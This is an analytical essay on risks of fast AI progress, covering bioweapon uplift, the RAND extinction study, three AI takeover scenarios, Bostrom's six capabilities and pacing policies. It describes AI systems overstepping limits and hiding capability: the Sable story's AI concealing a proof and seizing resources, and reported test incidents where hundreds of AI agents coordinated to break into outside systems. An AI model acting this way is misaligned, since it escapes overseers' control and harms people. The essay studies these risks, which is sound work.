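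Mitre warns that what governments believe about a rival's AI could matter as much as what the AI can do. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful. Secret AI research would be harder to detect by satellite than missile sites.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a comfortable lead, part of which they could use to make AI safe. He considers an early arms-control treaty too unstable, because each side would gain too much by breaking it. But China might find this lead intolerable, since he also argues that it could let its holder disarm a nuclear power. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer an alternative. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding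 strategic disaster, whichever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race.

### Biological weapons and the people who could use them

Conquering a country takes more strength than its defenders have, but a small group can do enormous harm where attack is much easier than defence. For this reason, Amodei worries about biology more than any other field. He argues that few people could carry out a major biological attack, and those who could are usually disciplined professionals with a lot to lose. People who want to kill at random rarely have the skill or patience to do it this way. An AI that guided them through the work would remove that protection.

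A hypothetical example shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose 10,000 people have the necessary skill and one person in ten million would attempt an attack in any given year. The world should then expect one attempt every thousand years. If AI extended the skill to 100 million people, the world should expect ten attempts a year. Most might fail, but Amodei argues that one success could kill millions.

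Amodei answers sceptics who first said that AI offered nothing beyond a web search, and later that it could explain theory but not help in practice. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company added stronger safeguards. Mitre nevertheless stresses that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money, laboratories and trained members. Amodei expects AI to help most with this kind of practical difficulty.

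The objection he takes most seriously is that few violent people may want to use such a weapon, which could infect them too and would take months of patient work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he also thinks that the risk adds up over millions of people and several years, and that terrorists motivated by a cause have shown plenty of patience.

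Governments are also a concern. Aschenbrenner suggests that North Korea's weapons programme may be limited mainly by its small number of top scientists, a limit that AI could remove. Faster research could also bring new dangers sooner. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms that natural defences might not respond to, and judged that someone could plausibly make them within one to a few decades. If the relevant research sped up tenfold, that time would shrink to one to a few years.

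Defenders may fall behind because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise every part of the response. Under the rules of 2020, even the fastest vaccine would have needed 163 days. Infections that doubled every week would multiply about ten million times in that period, although real epidemics slow down as people isolate themselves or become immune.

Such a delay makes it more important to prevent attacks and prepare for them. Amodei wants AI companies to block dangerous requests, but the filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a competitor could save money by leaving them out. He also supports laws that require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders. He suggests that governments promise in advance to buy protective equipment at a fixed price in an emergency, so that manufacturers have a reason to keep stocks.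 MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest systems to detect new pathogens. These measures don't require superintelligence, but governments or companies would have to spend money on them without knowing whether an attack will happen.

### Could it kill everyone?

RAND's other 2025 study examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed if it tried. They did not count disasters that left a viable population, such as a disease that killed 99.99% of people and left about 800,000 alive.

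| Scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but no plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemics | Possible in principle, though isolated communities would be hard to reach |
| Deliberate extreme warming | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction through a pandemic, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They added that a combination of disasters could succeed where one would fail. In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer therefore thinks extinction could not happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer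 nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety.

The study carefully assesses what present tools could do, but this focus makes it less informative about a compressed century of progress. Its conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes about 12,000 warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, which some climate scientists dispute, but they consider one much more likely if a larger industrial base produced many times more weapons.

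The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, makes a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group calculates that about 0.01% of the population had to die. That figure excludes soldiers killed in the preceding days, and Germany also had an army ready to occupy the country. An AI trying to take control would need some substitute for that army, but once in control it could decide the population's fate without hurrying.

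## Takeover by an AI, and the capabilities it would need

An AI that tried to take control of the world would start without soldiers, territory or a body, so anyone who thinks it could succeed has to explain how it would make up for lacking them. The explanation differs across three well-known scenarios. In one, the AIs are no smarter than people, but there are a huge number of them. In the other two, they also invent things that people have not.

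All three assume that the AI's aims conflict with people's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote the earliest of them and deliberately set aside the question of whether companies would build such an AI.

### Three hundred million workers

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Karnofsky published on his blog in 2022, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. He assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job will take about 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computing that went into training could then supply a large workforce:

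- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work
- 10^16 ÷ 31.6 million seconds in a year ≈ 317 million years of work

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, which could make it possible to run billions of them.

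The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, because it reasoned at length before every action, there would be only 3 million, and the argument from numbers would be much weaker.

The steps so far need no technology beyond the AI itself, but the later ones are harder. People could switch off the computers, and AIs without bodies cannot occupy a city. Karnofsky thinks such a large population of AIs would find human allies, secure some computers against shutdown and eventually acquire enough military equipment to win. He calls this part speculative and does not estimate how long it would take. He compares the AIs to hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even without knowing what the attackers would do first.

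His argument also requires the AIs to cooperate. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs by saying that this balance of power fails if the AIs side with one another against people. But large groups with a common interest often fail to act together, which is one reason unpopular governments survive. Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily because they share the same aims, but models from competing companies would have less reason to cooperate.

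### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs Sable, its new model, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems. AI in Context's comparison of the story with a video version quotes the book's calculation that, at a hundred steps of thought per second on each chip, 16 hours produce more than a trillion steps. If each step were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

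Those 14,000 years of thinking produce a few theorems and a plan, but no new machine or medicine. For about the next five months, Sable gathers money, computers and influence, using skills that many people have but on a scale that no person could match. It then designs a disease, and over about two and a half years the population shrinks and robots replace the missing workers. Three years after the night of the test, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and become superintelligent. It develops its first molecular factories about a week later.

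Superintelligence therefore arrives after people have already lost control. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the story. In a faster one, Galvanic would have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

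Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a prediction. Another part of the supplement, *Resources for Part II*, notes that a series of plausible steps soon becomes unlikely as a whole. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of happening, there is only an 11% chance that all of them happen. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, just as anyone can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a person without knowing which moves it will make.

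In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster can beat a very strong engine in a slow game if the engine starts without its queen, and an AI on somebody else's computers starts at a much greater disadvantage. The comparison is good evidence that greater skill wins from an equal position, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

In the story, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis during its overnight run, but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention. Fourteen months after the book came out, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it and published the result. As far as anyone knows, Claude could not also outwit a whole company as Sable could, so skill at mathematics seems to be a poor guide to an AI's other abilities.

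### From faster research to robot factories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the research a takeover might involve. It followed about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it otherwise could in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027, ten times in June and 50 times in September. By then it has 300,000 copies of its AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers, but they speed up progress only 50-fold because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The company reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

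These numbers are close to Karnofsky's. In June the company runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its computing power. Its full computing power could run about 4 million copies, which at 30 to 50 times human speed would do the work of 125 to 210 million people.

The physical part of the scenario takes much longer. By mid-2028 the superintelligent AIs have experienced a century of thinking in six months, but they still need factories. Special economic zones, where governments waive most rules, produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a hostile AI would wait before killing people until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

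The million robots a month in *AI 2027* comes to 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière's higher estimate was 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, two years after the scenario's date. But their estimate doesn't account for superintelligent managers, and *AI 2027* counts robots of every kind, so the scenario's figure is high but not absurd.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously expects slow change, because better AI and a bigger economy each depend on the other. In *AI 2027*, the bottlenecks to AI progress are overcome within months, so superintelligence is already available to work on the bottlenecks to automation.

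The AI also needs people to trust it, which takes no new technology. In the scenario, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 in the autumn of 2027 to keep using a model that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that their story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe it and China is a few months behind. In a second ending, the company slows down and people keep control, but a small group of company leaders and officials holds the power.

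The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved in both directions. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a later update put superintelligence in 2034 and dropped the date for human extinction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%.

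METR then published its estimates for Anthropic. If progress there was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, there will be an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

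That is a large revision to base mainly on one uncertain measurement. The same calculation gives only 1.3 if it uses METR's estimate for all developers, which is 1.4. The revision also applies only to the research half of the scenario, because METR measured nothing that bears on how soon robots could run a power station.

| | Karnofsky | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the AI when people lose control | Human level | Roughly that of a very able person | Far beyond any person |
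| Steps that need mainly numbers and ordinary skill | Earning money, finding allies, securing computers (no time given) | Much the same, about 5 months | Lobbying and giving advice, alongside the other steps |
| Steps that need new technology | Possibly weapons and robots (no time given) | A disease and robots, about 2½ years; molecular factories, about a week | Better AI, about 9 months; robots and weapons, about 2½ years |
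| Total | Not given | About 3 years | About 3 years from automated coding |

Both dated scenarios take about three years, most of it spent replacing human workers. AI research becomes extremely fast in both, but the physical economy still determines how long the takeover takes. Molecular manufacturing is the only step without this constraint, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Bostrom's six capabilities

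In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking power. He calls them superpowers because the advantage comes from being far better at them than everyone else.

| Capability | What it unlocks | Dependence on the physical world | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Potentially the other five | Moderate: needs chips | Good evidence of a modest speed-up |
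| Strategy | Better use of the other five | Low | Weak, mostly from games |
| Persuasion | Money, allies and permission | Low | Moderate: AI changes opinions in experiments |
| Hacking | Computers, money and information | Low | Strong |
| Technology research | Weapons, robots and better chips | Low in mathematics, high in biology and industry | Strong in mathematics, weak elsewhere |
| Economic production | Money and equipment for everything else | Low for software, high for goods | Strong for software, weak for goods |

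Bostrom puts self-improvement first because an AI that excelled at it could use it to acquire the other capabilities. That is plausible for hacking and mathematics, where an AI can practise on a computer and see at once whether it has succeeded. It is less clear for persuasion, since even a brilliant newcomer to politics has to learn who owes favours to whom. The feedback loop in AI research might also fade before it produced anything far beyond human ability. Self-improvement is the most powerful of the six capabilities, but it is not essential, since Karnofsky's scenario does not need the loop.

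The clearest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from hacking. During cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. METR investigated the largest case, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact and that about 700 had joined the attack. AI agents can therefore cooperate in large numbers without being told to, which makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation more plausible. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI agents seek power. The OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents found recklessness but no attempt at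 concealment. The incidents also don't show that AI could defeat a well-defended military network. An AI planning a takeover would presumably avoid attracting so much attention, although break-ins that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

Experiments on AI persuasion have found smaller effects than one would expect from a "superpower". Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Both studies measured what people said they believed after a conversation.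 Persuading an official to hand over a power station is much harder, because the official has colleagues to consult, rules to follow and time to reconsider.

An AI could gain a lot from persuading a few willing people. Hiscott mentions Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that an AI can attract money without deceiving anyone about what it is, although most of the value came from speculators' enthusiasm, and amusing a crowd does not give an AI power over a government.

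Strategy is the hardest of the six to test, because nobody can rerun a war or an election to see whether a different plan would have worked. Games offer a substitute. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy, which is simpler than real politics because its rules are short and everyone can see the board.

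For technology research and economic production, much depends on how quickly an AI could shorten the wait for experiments and factories. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilisation of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and other outstanding people, all running at 10,000 times human speed, who would soon start working to reduce that bottleneck. They probably would, but their first improvements would require experiments and new equipment, which would still take as long as they do now.

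An AI would need different capabilities at different times. Self-improvement would matter most at the start, because it could improve several of the others at once. The AI could use hacking and persuasion to gain computers and allies within weeks. Physical production would do less than self-improvement to advance the other capabilities, but an AI would need it before it could do without humanity. It is also the furthest from ready of the six capabilities.

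### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that an AI with the right abilities could take control of the world. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings and argue that intelligence alone provides little of it. People today are no more intelligent by nature than people were 10,000 years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one of those tools, which increases people's abilities, including their ability to defend themselves.

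Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI gets power only when somebody gives it access to something important, such as a bank's payments or a country's drones. Organisations do this slowly where mistakes would be serious, and first want to see the system work reliably on less important tasks. Even the best military strategist commands no troops until a government appoints them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments on persuasion don't contradict this, because changing an opinion does little harm to a person's interests.

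Defenders of the takeover scenarios reply that the most cautious organisations do not determine how quickly AI is adopted. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, so the companies that build the strongest systems are among the quickest to rely on them. Even governments can be less careful than the argument assumes. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* cites the US Defense Department contract that Elon Musk's company xAI won in July 2025, while its chatbot Grok was calling itself Hitler. A contract is much less than control of a weapon, but the episode suggests that a public failure need not stop an organisation from adopting AI.

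Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability does not turn into power by itself, which weakens any scenario in which a clever AI seizes control. This is a weaker objection to *AI 2027*, where people hand over control one useful step at a time and the AI behaves well throughout. Testing an AI on less important tasks first protects better against an unreliable system than against one that performs reliably until it no longer needs permission. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much control governments and companies will give up to stay ahead of a rival.

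### Sudden or gradual

William MacAskill takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but found the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing when he reviewed it in September 2025. He objected that the book relies on a sudden leap from AIs that people can control to one they cannot. If abilities grow gradually, developers can study the failures of weaker systems and use those systems to help make the next ones safe.

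In their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of sudden leaps by citing Hiroshima, which revealed overnight that atomic bombs existed, and ChatGPT, which appeared a year after experts had said that AI would not master language soon. The bomb is a poor example because it surprised the public but not the physicists who had spent three years building it. Their better reply is that even gradual progress includes a first moment when an AI could take over, and no earlier test can reproduce that moment exactly. MacAskill is still partly right, since developers could learn from slightly weaker AIs, as bridge engineers learn from slightly smaller bridges. How much they could learn depends on how long each stage lasts. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months.

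MacAskill also argued that an AI with imperfect aims might not try to take over, because it might prefer a small but certain gain to a gamble. Suppose people offer an AI 1% of the world's resources if it cooperates, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If it values all the resources a hundred times as much as 1% of them, it should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If instead each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of value, starting from zero at a millionth of the total, then 1% is worth 4 units and everything is worth 6. The AI should then cooperate unless its chance of success is above 4/6, or about 67%.

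Such a bargain could work with an AI that is not yet sure of winning. The AI would have to believe that people will keep their promise, and people would have to know roughly what the AI values. The bargain would also become less secure as the AI's chances of winning improved. Karnofsky favours a compromise too, if AIs turn out to deserve rights, but he doubts that AIs able to defeat humanity entirely would settle for one.

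In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions an earlier part of the argument, the expectation that self-improving AI will reach a level far beyond human intelligence. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also points out that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. He thinks that the hypothesis needs strong evidence because it predicts rapid growth sustained over a very long range, and that its supporters have not provided that evidence.

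The models that predict an explosion already include most of these objections. Forethought's calculation allows for ideas getting harder to find and still makes acceleration more likely than not. *AI 2027* also assumes limits. It suggests that at a hundredfold speed-up, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. Training would then be 32 to 1,000 times cheaper within about five weeks. Thorstad is still right that nobody knows how far the process would go.

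The chess example also partly supports his opponents. If each doubling of computing adds 60 rating points, a thousandfold increase adds about 600, and a player with a 600-point lead scores about 97% against the weaker one. A steady gain in ability can therefore produce an overwhelming advantage in a contest, provided that the two sides start with equal forces. If Karnofsky is right, an AI population would not need that advantage, because 300 million AI workers could be dangerous even if none ever became much cleverer than a person.

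## Decisions and institutions that do not speed up

Faster research leaves people less time to respond to the dangers it creates, whether they come from a state, a small group or an AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by retelling the century from 1925 to 2025 as if it had all happened by 1935.

In their version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima a little over three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty new states win independence and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

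If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast Kennedy and Khrushchev could think, only the dates of events would change. The damage comes from technology speeding up while people think, learn and negotiate at their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At a hundredfold speed-up, people would be awake for about ten minutes a day, and at a thousandfold speed-up, about one minute.

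Elections would not speed up either. In the compressed century, everything up to 1966 would happen during Calvin Coolidge's term, which ran from March 1925 to March 1929. He would have had to deal with Hitler, the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis before American voters could replace him.

In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and his advisers had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a naval blockade. Several of them first favoured air strikes, without knowing that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 14 hours. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

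The 31-hour crisis is somewhat misleading, because much of the crisis consisted of people thinking and talking, which AI would not make ten times as fast. If only technical progress sped up, the crisis might still last 13 days, but those days would contain 130 days of technical progress at a tenfold speed-up and 36 years at a thousandfold. The weapons under discussion could become obsolete before negotiators reached an agreement, at least where the new weapons did not need new factories.

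### What a deadline covers

The same arithmetic applies to existing laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

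Amodei proposed a different kind of time limit in November 2026. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait on its own. The table shows how many years of progress at the human pace would fit into each period:

| Rule | Tenfold speed-up | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | 30 days | 10 months | 8 years |
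| Anthropic's 14 days | 4½ months | 4 years | 38 years |
| California's 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 41 years |
| Proposed wait, 60 days | 20 months | 16 years | 164 years |
| Proposed wait, 90 days | 2½ years | 25 years | 246 years |

METR measured progress at Anthropic at about 1.9 times the earlier pace. At that rate, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline covers less than six days of progress at the earlier pace, so it is adequate for now. At a thousandfold speed-up, a company would have to report within about four minutes to give officials the same warning. Officials would still have to read the report, investigate and decide what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

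The long periods in the last two rows are less alarming than they look. A reporting deadline lets research continue before officials are informed, so it protects less as research speeds up. A waiting period restricts the research itself, and the restriction gets tighter as research speeds up, because the models allowed to do the research fall further behind the newest ones.

Suppose that models improve at a rate proportional to the ability of the models doing the research, and that those models must be at least 60 days old. Ability then grows at a continuous rate r per day, which satisfies

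r = k × e^(−60r)

where k is the rate without a wait. Solving this for several speeds gives:

| Time for ability to double without a wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 180 days | 218 days |
| 30 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 40 days |
| 1 day | 15 days |

The wait makes each doubling only about a fifth longer at the slowest of these speeds, but 15 times as long at the fastest. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

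### Slowing the research

The idea had support inside the AI companies before Amodei proposed a mechanism. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask it to use them.

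In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation in November. Besides the waiting period, the legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees. These evaluators might do most to solve the reporting problem, because they could see an incident as it happened. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

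Amodei still opposes a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it, whereas a pause means stopping and later restarting. He complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

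Two sets of calculations suggest that the proposed wait would delay AI progress by months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

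Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so they are not independent. They also assume that companies apply the wait throughout the acceleration. But even if the real delay were twice as long, it would fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Four months is also less than the fastest vaccine would have needed under the rules of 2020.

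A shorter delay can still be useful. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), this let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In Lifland's model, however, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

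The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's measures are far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of models separate full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

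International competition limits how long any one country can wait. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A 126-day delay would use up a third to two thirds of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and concludes that it would require an agreement with China. He favors pausing first, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

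David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the plan for a different reason. He called it regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Sacks had already treated the alarm about AI as a political ploy in September, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off new demands for regulation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

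*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leaders of several dominant companies asking for limits on the same day, which makes regulatory capture a reasonable concern. Large companies can afford auditors that a start-up cannot. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period would most disadvantage the company that had just trained the strongest model. His motives also don't affect whether the waiting period would work.

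PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. In December a California senator introduced SB 27, which would put a waiting period into state law and limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill's limits would apply from 1 April 2027, less than four months after its introduction, while SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect.

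Delay also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or wait, perhaps for a better surgeon, while facing a small risk of death each day. About 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 126-day delay would lead to about 2 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about one in 4,000. By this measure, even a modest safety benefit justifies a four-month delay, though a delay of several decades would be much harder to defend.

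MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the fastest period sooner to keep it manageable. If companies found some of the easy improvements in software now, fewer would remain to arrive all at once when AI takes over the research. This would spread the change over more years but start it before governments had finished preparing. Starting sooner also makes sense only if the early improvements do not help companies reach full automation much faster, and nobody can be sure of that.

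### Defences before weapons

Pacing slows dangerous and protective research alike. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants faster progress on defences such as better ventilation against airborne disease and more secure software, without giving a central authority control over all research.

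In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will ever discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Whether instructions count as such a recipe depends partly on what the world has already built, so the order of development matters. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if everyone has an effective shield before anyone has many missiles.

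Defences have to be installed in time, however, as well as invented before the weapons they stop. Suppose that researchers working at the human pace would invent a defence ten years before the weapon, and that installing it everywhere takes two years however fast research goes. The defence would then be ready eight years early. If research speeds up tenfold, the weapon appears only a year after the defence is invented, so the defence is ready a year late. In this example, any speed-up above fivefold makes the defence late, even though researchers still invent it first.

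Standards for replacing today's encryption were ready two years before AI found the weaknesses, but most of the switch had yet to happen. Defence-first research therefore helps most if governments and companies start installing its results before research speeds up much further.

Nielsen also warns that there might be no defence against some recipes. His deliberately far-fetched example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth. The only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it, but someone would have to recognise the danger before anyone made the discovery. Defensive research can be dangerous too. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". The missile shield, for example, could also protect an aggressor.

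### Faster decisions with AI

If people decide too slowly, AI could help them decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI systems that check claims and arguments, forecast the effects of policies and teach politicians what they need to know. They also imagine AI negotiators that could see both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the terms. Rivals could then reach agreements they now miss because neither dares to reveal its position.

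AI would speed up some parts of a decision much more than others. Suppose a government needs twelve months to make a rule: eight to gather evidence and write drafts, and four to consult the public and vote. If AI does the first part 20 times as fast, the rule takes 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 months, which is only 2.7 times as fast overall. Officials could shorten the consultation too, but then fewer people would have time to find mistakes or object.

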